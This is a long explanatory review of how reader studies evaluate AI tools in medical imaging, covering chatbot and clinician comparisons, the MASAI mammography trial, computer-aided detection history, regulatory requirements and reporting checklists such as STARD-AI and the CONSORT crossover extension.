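Onur, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, did put AI and clinicians on the same cases. Five free chatbots and three anaesthetists looked at ultrasound images from 115 heart surgery patients and judged whether a local anaesthetic had spread properly between the chest muscles. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for guessing:

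| Measured against | Anaesthetists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| A senior expert's final answer | 76.9% to 91.9% | 44.6% to 66.9% |
| Each anaesthetist's own answers | 57.7% to 72.4% | 42.3% to 64.9% |

The senior expert saw the three anaesthetists' answers before deciding and agreed with their majority in all 115 cases, so the top row favours the anaesthetists. In the bottom row, where each anaesthetist is compared only with the other two, the best chatbot, Kimi K2.6, has scores that overlap with theirs. The other four chatbots scored close to chance.

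The chatbots also had very different thresholds. Grok 4.3 rated the spread as successful in 108 of the 115 patients, and GPT-5.5 in only 14. Five more patients had received no injection, yet 17 of the 25 chatbot answers for them reported anaesthetic in the tissue. All 20 human answers for these patients were correct, although the lack of needle pictures in their image sets may have revealed that they had received no injection. The results apply to the free versions available in June 2026, not to stronger or specialised systems.

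#### Prompts and repeated runs

A language model may answer the same question differently on another run. ClinGeX had a repeat consistency of 87.9% to 93.7%, so about one answer in ten could change. Onur and colleagues asked each chatbot only once per case, so they could not measure repeat consistency.

If an AI is right on 80% of 200 cases, the standard error of that figure is 2.8 percentage points. When each case is a separate conversation, random variation between runs is independent across cases, and the standard error already includes it. Averaging several runs would reduce the standard error somewhat.

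Changing the prompt's wording can shift many answers at once, much as changing the reader would. If accuracy varies between reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, the total standard error is √(2.8² + 3²), or 4.1 points. Adding cases does not reduce the part due to the prompt, but averaging accuracy over five prompts would reduce the total to about 3.1 points.

A hospital that will always use one fixed prompt and model version can ignore the variation between prompts and between versions. This variation matters when clinicians will write their own prompts, or when the provider can change the model without notice. Onur and colleagues used one prompt, which misspelt "fascial" as "facial", and did not test whether the error affected the answers. They also had no record of the exact model versions behind the chatbots.

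### Where the AI alone is ahead

On several imaging tasks, AI alone is now more accurate than the average clinician in a reader study. It has also outperformed clinicians who were using it, both for prostate cancer on MRI and for bleeding within brain tissue in the CT study with five radiographers.

*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.92 for the AI and 0.88 for 68 unaided radiologists on CT scans from 391 patients (p = 0.001). In mammography, the comparison with 101 radiologists established only that the AI was non-inferior. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer model, VersaMammo, was better than junior and mid-level radiologists at assigning BI-RADS scores and close to senior ones. On chest radiographs, the AI in Collab-CXR was better than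 most of the radiologists.

The lead does not extend to every finding, even within one type of scan, as qER's poor results for mass effect showed.

AI has also not shown a lead over routine hospital readings of prostate MRI. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* compared licensed software with the original readings of 959 patients who all had biopsies. The AUC was 0.739 for the AI and 0.763 for the radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* studied 252 patients at six British sites and found an AUC of 0.91 for the AI and 0.95 for radiologists working with a multidisciplinary team. However, the researchers counted patients with a negative scan and no biopsy as free of cancer, which favours the radiologists.

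## What a reader study says about clinical practice

Clinicians in a reader study work under conditions that differ from their ordinary day:

| In the reading session | In practice |
|---|---|
| No patient's care depends on the answer | A missed cancer or a needless biopsy harms someone |
| Researchers choose the mix of cases | Most patients may be healthy |
| The reader works undisturbed | Colleagues and phone calls interrupt |
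| The answer is final | A doubtful reading can lead to another scan or a biopsy |

Any of these can change how readily a reader calls a case positive. The FDA warns that readers may behave differently when they know their answers will not affect patients. Practice also imposes limits that study readers don't face. Australian standards, for example, ask breast screening services to keep recalls to about 10% of women at a first screen and 5% at later ones.

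Like the effect of prevalence, these effects cancel out only partly when researchers compare aided with unaided reading. A reader with plenty of time can examine each false mark and dismiss it, but may not do so at the end of a long shift.

### The same radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic

*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared how nine experienced radiologists interpreted mammograms in the clinic with how they reread the same mammograms in a laboratory. On average they performed better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and they also differed less from one another there.

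Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had ten Australian screen readers each reread about 200 of their own past cases. The readers' overall accuracy tended to be higher in the test than it had been at work. Soh and colleagues point out that the radiologists in the earlier study had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory, which could explain why they did better at work.

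However, regression to the mean probably also affected the Australian result. The team aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had found at work and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed clinical sensitivity at about 50%. A reader who missed a cancer once has a fair chance of finding it on a second look, so sensitivity would probably have risen in any setting. Five other readers interpreted one of these sets twice in the laboratory and found a median of 70% of the cancers both times, although the original reader had found only half.

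Soh and colleagues also measured how closely each reader's test answers agreed with their clinical ones, using a coefficient that equals 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers had the women's earlier mammograms for comparison and 0.69 when they did not. The five readers who repeated the same laboratory session had a coefficient of 0.77 between the two sessions. With two readings per case, a coefficient of 0.5 means no correlation, so 0.72 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.44 and 0.77 to one of 0.54. Readers are fairly inconsistent even when conditions stay the same, and moving from the clinic to a test made them only slightly more so.

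In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 30% of planted cancers at work but 12% in the laboratory, which also suggests that readers perform better in tests than in practice. The clinical half was realistic, because radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report, and none reported recognising a planted case. But each case was read only once in the clinic, so the 30% comes from 50 readings and has a 95% Wilson interval of 19% to 44%.

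These experiments differ even in which setting produced better results, so no standard correction can predict sensitivity in practice from the sensitivity measured in a reader study.

### Do good test readers do well at work?

A test could give the wrong absolute level of performance and still identify the better radiologists. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared the test results of 83 American radiologists with their records in practice. Each radiologist read one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them later read a fifth set.

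Across all five sets, the rank correlation between test and practice was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and both could be due to chance. The highest correlation was 0.46, for sensitivity on the two sets that had only 15 cancers, many of them hard to see. On sets with 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero.

Chance explains part of this weakness. Suppose each radiologist's true sensitivity is the same in both settings, and these sensitivities have a standard deviation of 8 points across radiologists. The standard error of a radiologist's measured sensitivity would be about 11 points on a test with 15 cancers, and nearly 7 points in a clinical record with 26 cancers, the average for the radiologists whose sensitivity the team could estimate. The two measurements would then have a correlation of only about 0.45. A correlation of 0.46 is therefore encouraging, but 0.15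 is low even after allowing for chance.

Radiologists' average sensitivity was 69% on the tests and 87% in practice, but the two figures come from different cases and different definitions of a correct answer. Miglioretti and colleagues also compared the test readings with the original clinical readings of the same mammograms, mostly by other radiologists. Sensitivity was about the same in both settings, at 72% to 83% on the tests and 73% to 83% in the clinic. Specificity was higher on the tests, at 62% to 69%, than in the clinic, at 47% to 62%.

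A study of an AI tool needs to predict how much the tool will change radiologists' accuracy, even if it doesn't rank individual radiologists correctly. The history of computer-aided detection in mammography directly tests whether studies can make that prediction.

### Computer-aided mammography as a precedent

The 1990 reader study of computer-aided detection was favourable, and the first commercial system followed in 1998, but not every experiment found a benefit. In one by Taplin and colleagues, described in Patient Care Online, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without the software, six months apart. Of the cancers that appeared within a year, they identified 63.2% without the software and 62% with it.

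Large studies of routine use came later. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published results from 43 American screening centres, seven of which had adopted computer-aided detection between 1998 and 2002. At those seven centres, the figures were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Specificity fell by more than chance would explain, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity also rose, but that could be due to chance. In the bell-curve model of reading, the distance d between the curves for diseased and disease-free cases was 2.15 before the software was introduced and 2.13 after. The radiologists had lowered their threshold for calling a case abnormal without getting better at telling cancer from normal tissue.

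These radiologists were new to the software and read mostly film, so they might have improved with experience. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues published a comparison of digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about 496,000 read with computer-aided detection and 130,000 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Neither study was randomised, so the centres or women with the software may have differed from the others, but a large benefit should still have been visible in half a million mammograms.

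One likely reason for the disappointment is the number of false marks. Imagine software that marks 85% of cancers and puts an average of two false marks on every examination:

| | Cancers | True marks | False marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader study, 200 women | 100 | 85 | 400 |
| Screening, 1,000 women | 5 | 4 | 2,000 |

About one in six marks in the study is on a cancer, compared with about one in 470 in screening. Each mark in the study therefore deserves attention, but a radiologist who gives every mark the same attention in screening will recall many healthy women. A radiologist who has learned to ignore the marks will get little help from them.

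Current AI generally makes far fewer false marks than the software of the 1990s, so it will not necessarily fail in the same way. But the history of that software shows that a gain in reader studies can disappear in practice, and that the loss can take years to discover. Nine years passed between the first approval and the study by Fenton and colleagues.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in actual screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, with the AI's output available. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) reports that radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI support, without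 more false alarms. The number of readings fell by 44%.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, the ones that surface between screening rounds. The trial's 2026 report in *The Lancet* gives these results:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
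| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The 16% reduction in invasive interval cancers, from 89 cases without AI to 75 with it, could also be due to chance. The trial therefore did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers. However, it did show that a large increase is unlikely even when radiologists do little more than half the usual reading, which is useful to screening services short of radiologists.

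Unlike a reader study, the trial also shows how the number of extra cancers detected compares with the drop in interval cancers. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screen. Some would have been found then, at a later stage, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those women would harm them without any benefit.

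These extra cancers also raise measured sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total number of screen-detected and interval cancers. If the double-reading group had found 65 more slow-growing cancers and still had all 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 77.9%. More than half of the gain attributed to AI could therefore have occurred without preventing any interval cancers.

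A reader study can include old mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer, and count how many of these women readers would recall with AI. But it cannot show whether further tests would have confirmed the cancer, or what would have happened to a woman whose cancer the AI helped to find. MASAI could address these questions because it randomly assigned which women's mammograms the AI assessed. Without the AI, the two groups should have had similar numbers of cancers found at screening and afterwards, so researchers can attribute differences in either number to the way radiologists worked.

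The result applies to screening in which two readers assess each mammogram. In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026), the American radiologist Wendie Berg calls replacing one of two readers "an excellent use case for AI" but points out that American mammograms usually have only one reader. She also notes that the trial covered four Swedish centres and a single round of screening. If AI mainly detects cancers earlier, there should be fewer left to find in the next round, so later rounds will help show whether the extra 76 cancers were ones that would otherwise have been found later.

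### Four chest X-ray tools on consecutive patients

A reader study can also come closer to practice by using patients as they arrive. Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich included 1,200 consecutive patients who had chest radiographs. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read all the cases five times, once unaided and once with each of four commercial AI tools, at intervals of 14 days. They looked for five kinds of abnormality, including lung nodules and fluid around the lungs.

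EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports that none of the tools consistently made the radiologists more accurate. For nodules and fluid, some radiologists became less accurate with some tools because they raised more false alarms. Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case. That would save 10 to 28 minutes a day for someone who reads 100 chest radiographs.

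Four of the five radiologists also felt more confident with AI. With some combinations of radiologist and tool, the radiologist requested senior review less often, and with one, the radiologist recommended fewer CT scans. But there were 20 combinations, so chance alone would produce one result significant at the 5% level on average.

Verification bias may have hidden some of the benefit. The reference standard was the final clinical report, supplemented by CT where patients had one, so marking a nodule that the original radiologist overlooked could count as a false alarm. This problem is harder to avoid with consecutive cases, because most patients with an apparently normal radiograph have no further tests. Researchers who choose their cases can include only patients with a firm diagnosis, but the mix of cases is then less natural.

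The readings still took place in study sessions, so Lemke and colleagues removed only one of the differences between a reader study and clinical practice. Even so, their results give reason not to assume that a gain on an enriched set will carry over to everyday patients.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, most imaging software reaches the market through a *510(k)* submission, in which the manufacturer argues that its product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA's guidance on reader studies for these submissions dates from 2012, and the current version was issued in September 2022. The FDA lists it as final, but it is not binding. The word "should" in the guidance marks a recommendation, and manufacturers can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

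The guidance covers *computer-assisted detection*, meaning software that directs a clinician's attention to possible abnormalities on radiology images. It leaves out several other kinds of AI:

| Software | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Marks possible abnormalities for the clinician | Yes |
| Helps to diagnose an abnormality that the clinician has found | No |
| Moves urgent scans up the queue | No |
| Guides the taking of images | No |
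| Works during an operation | No |

For products outside its scope, the agency advises manufacturers to ask what evidence it will want.

FDA describes an enriched reader study as a "possible surrogate for a field test", for instance when a field test would be impractical. It wants the study to be well controlled because a laboratory can't easily reproduce clinical conditions. Studies usually compare reading with the software to unaided reading, but a manufacturer may instead compare its software with the product already on sale. Such a comparison can show that the new software is as good as the old without showing that either helps clinicians.

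Some products must also meet legally binding conditions called *special controls*. In 2020 the FDA moved software for detecting breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, and lung nodules or tooth decay on radiographs into its middle risk class. To use the lighter 510(k) route, manufacturers must show that the software improves readers' performance in the patients it is meant for, when clinicians use it as instructed. They must also specify the tests and data in advance.

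An enriched laboratory study can satisfy this condition, so even the early mammography software might have met it. Manufacturers do not have to show that patients live longer or that the gain persists in routine use.

The European Union and Great Britain require clinical evidence suited to a product's purpose, but it does not have to come from a reader study. Since June 2025, Great Britain has also required manufacturers to monitor their products more strictly once they are in use, when a lost benefit would become apparent.

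Comparing aided with unaided reading cannot show how well some new products work, because they report images that no radiologist reads. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that the German company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast screens without a radiologist looking at them. The most important measure for such software is how many cancers it wrongly clears, and a typical enriched set is too small to estimate that precisely. If software wrongly clears 2% of cancers, a set with 200 cancers will contain about four such mistakes, and the 95% interval for the error rate would run from 0.8% to 5%. Among 100,000 women with 500 cancers, that would mean between four and 25 missed cancers.

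### An affordable filter or final evidence

The main arguments for reader studies are that they cost less and take less time than prospective trials. The MASAI trial began screening women in 2021 and reported its interval cancers in 2026, and its results concern version 1.7 of Transpara. Developers can release several new versions in that time. A reader study needs a few hundred old cases and some weeks of clinicians' time, so a company can repeat it when the software changes substantially. It also exposes no patient to an untested tool. If readers cannot use a tool well in a quiet room with plenty of abnormal cases, they are unlikely to do better on a busy shift.

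The case against relying on them is that passing is too easy. Suppose that 30 of 100 new tools would truly improve diagnosis in practice. A reader study finds a benefit for 80% of those, but also for 40% of the other 70, because their laboratory gains will not last:

| | Would help in practice | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 30 | 70 |
| Pass the reader study | 24 | 28 |

The study works well as a filter, removing 42 tools that were not worth a trial and only six good ones. But it is poor final evidence, because a hospital that buys a tool on the strength of the study alone has a less than even chance of getting one that helps. Hospitals often have to rely on a reader study anyway, because it is frequently the best evidence they have. The true proportions are unknown, since few tools have gone through both a reader study and a trial.

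A useful tool can also fail a reader study that tests the wrong use. In the MASAI trial, software took over part of the second radiologist's work. A study of whether the software makes a single radiologist more accurate would not have measured that benefit, nor would one that ignored reading time.

Hospitals that cannot run a trial could still check a tool after buying it. Evans and colleagues suggest using planted cases, as they did, for routine audit. A department that added two known cases a week to its normal work would have about 100 readings after a year, made under real conditions by people who did not know which cases were planted. If it showed the AI's output on a random half of them, it could compare aided with unaided reading. With only 50 readings per condition, one department could detect only a large effect, so several hospitals would have to pool their results. They would also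 need to keep planted cases out of real patients' records, which Evans and colleagues did by inventing names and numbers and blocking the official reports.

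## Reporting the study: STARD, STARD-AI and what they leave out

Doctors and hospitals usually know a reader study only from its published report. If the authors leave out the order of the readings, for example, nobody else can tell how much of the gain might be due to practice. Two checklists cover what a report should include, STARD for diagnostic accuracy studies in general and STARD-AI for those that involve AI. Both are useful, but neither was designed for crossover studies with several readers.

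### What STARD 2015 is for

A group of researchers and editors published the original Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) list in 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) replaced it with a one-page list of 30 items. The items follow the order of a scientific article, from the title and abstract through methods, results and discussion to registration and funding. They are meant to give people enough information to judge whether a result may be biased and which patients it applies to.

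EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist* is a form on which authors record where in the paper each item appears or why they left it out. EQUATOR, an initiative to improve the reporting of health research, recommends consulting the guideline early in a project, but a checklist is not a guide to choosing a study design.

A completed STARD checklist doesn't show that the study was good. For example, Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) explain in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* that one item requires authors to state what readers knew about the patients, without recommending for or against withholding information from readers. Reviewers use other tools, such as QUADAS-2, to rate the risk of bias.

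Onur and colleagues, who compared five chatbots with three anaesthetists, followed STARD-AI when writing their paper but state that they did not use it to design the study. They report that all the raters saw the cases in the same fixed order, that they registered the study eight months after recruitment began, and that its main outcome changed along the way. Thorough reporting lets others see these problems but does not fix them. A team could also satisfy the registration item by giving only a number, leaving others to look up the dates.

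Checklists have improved reporting slightly. After the 2003 version of STARD appeared, papers reported an average of 1.4 more items than before (95% CI 0.7 to 2.2), according to Bossuyt and colleagues. Requiring authors to use the checklist may help more. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compared 39 articles that the journal *Radiology* published in 2015 with 27 from 2019, when STARD was mandatory there. The share stating objectives and hypotheses rose from 31% to 59%, and the share explaining whether patients were a consecutive, random or convenience sample rose from 56% to 93%. Other changes over those four years may have contributed.

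### What STARD-AI adds

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* on 15 September 2025. They began with a literature review, a survey of experts and consultation with patients and the public. More than 240 people then took part in a Delphi process, in which participants rate proposals over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. After a consensus meeting, a steering committee settled the final list of items. The list keeps the content of STARD 2015 and has 18 new or modified items.

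*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 numbered items. The main additions are:

| Subject | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Datasets | Whether the data came from routine care, a new collection or a public source; how the team processed them; how the training, validation and test sets differ |
| Annotation | Who labelled the data, with what experience, and whether during the patient's care or afterwards |
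| Intended users | Who will use the tool and how much expertise they need |
| Errors and fairness | Any analysis of the tool's errors, and of whether it works less well for some groups |
| Openness | Commercial interests, access to data and code, and whether anyone can audit the stored outputs |

The item on intended users is important for reader studies. In FRACT-AI, emergency physicians gained far more than reporting radiographers, so an average gain means little unless the report also states who will use the software. But the item covers only the intended users, who may differ from the study's readers.

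The item on errors and fairness applies only "if undertaken", so a team can leave it blank if it never checked whether its software misses more fractures in older women than in younger men. The item on stored outputs is stricter. Onur and colleagues kept only the category number each chatbot chose, so nobody can now check the full answers.

*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, a review of AI guidelines, warns that STARD-AI may put authors off with its length and lacks detailed instructions for them.

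### Filling in the checklist for a crossover

Imagine a crossover study in which emergency doctors look for wrist fractures with and without an AI tool. These statements would satisfy ten of the STARD-AI items:

| Item | Sufficient statement |
|---|---|
| 3. Intended use | "Emergency doctors will see the software's marks while they read wrist radiographs, before a radiologist reports them." |
| 10. Selection of patients | "From 1 January 2025 we took every eligible patient in order, until we had 100 with a fracture and 100 without." |
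| 13. Devices and software | "The radiographs came from three machines, listed in the supplement. We used version 2.3 of the software." |
| 15c. Threshold | "The software marked any region that scored 50 or more, the manufacturer's setting. We fixed this before the study." |
| 16a. Reference standard | "Two bone radiologists judged each case from the radiograph and any later CT scan. A third settled disagreements." |
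| 17a and 17b. Who knew what | "The doctors saw the request form but not the reference diagnosis. The panel saw neither the doctors' answers nor the software's output." |
| 20. Missing results | "The software could not process three radiographs. We kept them in the analysis and showed them without marks." |
| 22. Sample size | "Using variances from a pilot, we calculated that 200 radiographs would give 80% power to detect a gain of 0.05 in AUC." |
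| 28. Match with practice | "Half of the radiographs showed a fracture, compared with about a fifth in our department." |
| 31. Accuracy | "The average AUC was 0.04 higher with the software (95% CI 0.01 to 0.07)." |

Someone who had read all ten of these statements would have a lot of useful information but still wouldn't know how many doctors took part, whether they all read unaided first, how long they waited between readings, or whether the confidence interval allows for differences between doctors.

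### Five facts that no item names

The gap arises because STARD-AI treats the AI tool as the *index test*, STARD's term for the test under evaluation. Its items cover how developers trained the tool, which software version the researchers used and who will use it. A crossover instead compares two ways of reading, by the same people. None of the 40 items names the following facts:

| Missing fact | Closest item | Why that item is not enough |
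|---|---|---|
| Number of readers | 15a: the index test "in sufficient detail to allow replication" | Authors can describe the software fully without mentioning the readers |
| Order of conditions | 5: whether the team planned data collection before or after the tests | It concerns the timing of the data collection, not which reading came first |
| Randomisation method | 10: a consecutive, random or convenience series | It concerns how patients entered the study |
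| Washout | 27: the interval between index test and reference standard | The washout is the interval between two readings of the same case |
| Variance from readers and cases | 31: accuracy and its precision | An interval that treats every reading as independent would satisfy it |

A strict interpretation of "replication" would cover most of these, since nobody can repeat a crossover without knowing the order of its conditions. The explanatory text for STARD 2015 also helps. In it, Cohen and colleagues note that the number, training and expertise of the people who read a test may be critical, because studies have often found that readers differ. They list readers among the possible sources of variation in accuracy. For a study comparing two kinds of mammography, they recommend a confidence interval for the difference that allows for the paired data. However, the checklist itself has no item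 for any of this.

The omission is partly deliberate. Bossuyt and colleagues wanted one list for every kind of medical test, including blood tests that need no interpretation, because they thought people would adopt it more readily than many separate lists. They call it a minimum and invite other groups to write extensions. Until someone writes one for reader studies, mistakes in these details can easily go unnoticed. The CT head study, for example, gives different washout periods in its paper and its registry entry, and nobody filling in the STARD-AI form would have had to look up either one.

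### What the crossover guideline for trials adds

CONSORT is the standard checklist for randomised trials. In *CONSORT 2010 statement*, Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) adapted 14 of its 25 items to crossover trials in which patients take two treatments in turn. The extension fills most of the gaps in STARD-AI if readers are substituted for patients and the reader study's two conditions for the treatments.

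The CONSORT extension to randomised crossover trials asks authors to justify using a crossover and to report the number and length of the periods, the washout, and their reasons for expecting little carry-over. It also asks how they generated the random order and who assigned participants to it. These details would make clear what a team means by "crossover". Dwan and colleagues cite a review of 72 registry records labelled as crossovers, in which almost a quarter of the trials had not randomised the order but had let participants change treatment during the trial.

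Papers following the extension should also report how many participants started, finished and entered the analysis, separately for each order and period. In the annotation experiment that lost a quarter of its participants before the second session, these counts would show whether more of the dropouts had started with the AI or without it. If people who disliked the AI were more likely to leave, the results from the remaining participants would make it look more helpful than it was.

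Results for each condition in each period are also valuable because they let readers compare the two orders, as the accuracy figures in the lung pathology study did. For yes-or-no answers, Dwan and colleagues want a table of matched pairs, which, unlike two separate 2×2 tables, shows how many answers changed in each direction.

They also warn against a once-popular analysis in which researchers tested for carry-over and discarded the second period if the result was significant. This gives biased answers because the same data are used to choose the analysis and to estimate the effect. A crossover of ordinary size also has too little power to detect carry-over reliably. With six readers in each order, a non-significant test would be almost no evidence that carry-over was absent, so authors should instead explain why they expect the washout to be long enough.

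The extension has its own gap, because drug trials have no equivalent of a reader study's cases. It recommends an analysis based on comparisons within each participant, such as a paired t-test. In a reader study, a paired t-test on the readers' gains would meet this recommendation but treat the cases as fixed. Authors therefore also need to report how they accounted for variation among cases.

### When to use CLAIM, DECIDE-AI and other guidelines

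*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues, 2024) updates a list first published in 2020. It covers AI in medical imaging generally, including studies that only develop a model. One item in the original *CLAIM* is the study's goal, and the examples include a feasibility study and a non-inferiority trial. This item is useful for reader studies, which may aim either to show a gain or to rule out a loss.

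Much of CLAIM concerns how developers labelled, divided and used their training data. Hospital researchers testing a commercial product often don't have this information and may have to ask the manufacturer for it.

DECIDE-AI applies at a later stage, when clinicians first use a tool on a small scale with patients whose care depends on it. It has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones, and concentrates on safety and on how people work with the tool. It treats clinicians as study participants, as well as the patients, so the report should describe their characteristics. It would be sensible for reader studies to describe their readers too, but DECIDE-AI does not cover laboratory studies of old cases, because they are not early clinical use.

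Two other guidelines cover related designs. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the protocol for STARD-AI, recommends TRIPOD-AI when the main aim is to develop or test a model that predicts a patient's individual risk. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (2025) applies if whole hospitals alternate between working with and without the AI.

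### What 34 published studies reported

The review of cancer imaging by Zhao and colleagues shows how much these gaps matter. The middle half of the 34 MRMC studies had between 4 and 10 readers. Eight studies had fewer than the minimum of four that Hillis and Schartz advise; seven of these had two readers and one had three. The number of images ranged from 28 to 1,166. On average, about half of the cases were cancers.

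The studies handled repeated reading of the same cases in several ways, which the review's table of studies allows anyone to count:

| Approach | Studies |
|---|---|
| At least four weeks between readings | 20 |
| A shorter minimum interval | 4 |
| Random allocation of images, to avoid rereading the same ones | 2 |
| No washout, because readers revised their first answer after seeing the AI's output | 4 |
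| Not reported | 4 |

Zhao and colleagues give the range of washout periods as one week to six months, but their table also lists a study in which readers waited only two to six hours. The table mentions reversing the order of the conditions for just one study.

Reviewers rated 17 studies as raising concerns about bias, with serious concerns in four, mainly because of the order of the readings, in which the reading with AI often came second. This rating depends on good reporting, because reviewers cannot assess a reading order that a paper does not describe.

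Zhao and colleagues also scored each study against CLAIM. On average, the studies met 55% of the criteria on the labels used to build the model, 66% of those on dividing the data and 31% of those on training. These low scores are weak evidence about the quality of the crossovers, since the criteria concern how the software was developed.

Pooled sensitivity was 12 points higher with AI and specificity 5 points higher, but Zhao and colleagues describe the overall improvement in accuracy as not statistically significant. They had to pool the aided and unaided results separately because only two studies gave a confidence interval for the difference.

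A small example shows what is lost without that interval. Suppose a paper reports a sensitivity of 70% unaided and 78% aided, each with a standard error of 4 points. The standard error of the gain is

√(4² + 4² − 2 × ρ × 4 × 4)

where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. The same readers and cases produced both, so ρ is probably well above zero, but nobody outside the team can calculate it from the published figures:

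| Correlation | Standard error of the gain | 95% interval for the gain of 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 points | −3 to 19 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 points | 3 to 13 |

If the correlation is 0.8, the AI clearly helps, but if there is no correlation, the same gain could be due to chance. Reporting a confidence interval for the gain would have resolved this.

The pooled figures have other weaknesses. Only one study stated its threshold, so the averages combine results from an unknown range of thresholds. The studies also covered different cancers, scans and readers. One used only oesophageal cancers that hospital radiologists had missed, which are far harder to detect than the cancers in an ordinary clinic.

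The pooled gain changed little when seven studies were excluded because they had no washout or did not describe how they dealt with rereading, so those studies do not explain it. In the remaining 16, sensitivity rose from 61% to 74% and specificity from 81% to 87%. But in most of those 16, all readers may still have read unaided first, and a long washout does not remove the effect of practice. Zhao and colleagues had too little data to test whether randomisation affected the results. They call for guidelines specific to MRMC studies, which would make such studies easier to find and have them report confidence intervals for the difference.

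### A core outcome set for reader studies

The Oxford-led project that began in June 2026 may meet part of that need. Its team is developing guidance on designing MRMC studies and a *core outcome set*, an agreed list of outcomes that every study of a certain kind should measure. Rachel Kuo, a plastic surgery registrar and doctoral researcher, leads the work.

According to the COMET Initiative registry entry, the team will collect candidate outcomes from a systematic review of MRMC studies and from interviews. Six groups (patients and the public, clinicians, regulators, AI researchers, methodologists, and NHS managers and buyers) will then rate each outcome's importance from 1 to 9 over three rounds. The team will also run focus groups with communities that are often left out of such research. Participants at a final meeting will settle the list and agree how to measure each outcome, or record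 that no suitable measure exists yet.

Better reporting won't make two studies comparable if they measure different things. For example, the rate of AI-induced errors varies greatly with the choice of denominator, so an agreed definition would let reviewers combine rates from different studies.

Part of the project's funding was still pending when the team registered it. The project will help researchers choose what to measure and how to set up a study, but the team does not commit to a reporting checklist in the registry entry. Authors will still have to combine STARD-AI with the crossover extension and add what both leave out.

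### A minimum list for the report

A report of a crossover reader study should state at least these facts, in the paper or its supplement:

| Subject | Facts to state |
|---|---|
| Cases | Where and when they arose, how the team chose them, how many had the disease, and how common it is in practice |
| Reference standard | Who or what decided the correct answer, with what information, and how often experts disagreed |
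| AI tool | Version, threshold, possible overlap with its training data, and cases it could not process |
| Readers | Number, profession, experience, recruitment, and previous use of similar AI |
| Preparation | Training with the tool, and what readers knew about its accuracy and the share of diseased cases |
| Allocation | Which readers interpreted which cases under which condition |
| Order | Which condition came first for each reader and case, and how the team randomised it |
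| Washout | The shortest and the typical interval between two readings of the same case |
| Primary outcome | One measure, how the team scored it, when they chose it, and any later change |
| Sample size | Numbers of readers and cases, the gain the study could detect, and the assumed variances |
| Analysis | The statistical method, whether it treats readers and cases as random or fixed, and the estimated variances |
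| Missing readings | Dropouts, skipped cases and unclear answers, for each order and session |
| Main result | Accuracy with and without AI, and the difference with its confidence interval |
| Detailed results | Sensitivity and specificity for each reader, and accuracy for each condition in each session |
| Effect of AI errors | How many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, separately for correct and incorrect AI output |
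| Records | Registration date, protocol, funding, and the manufacturer's part in the study |
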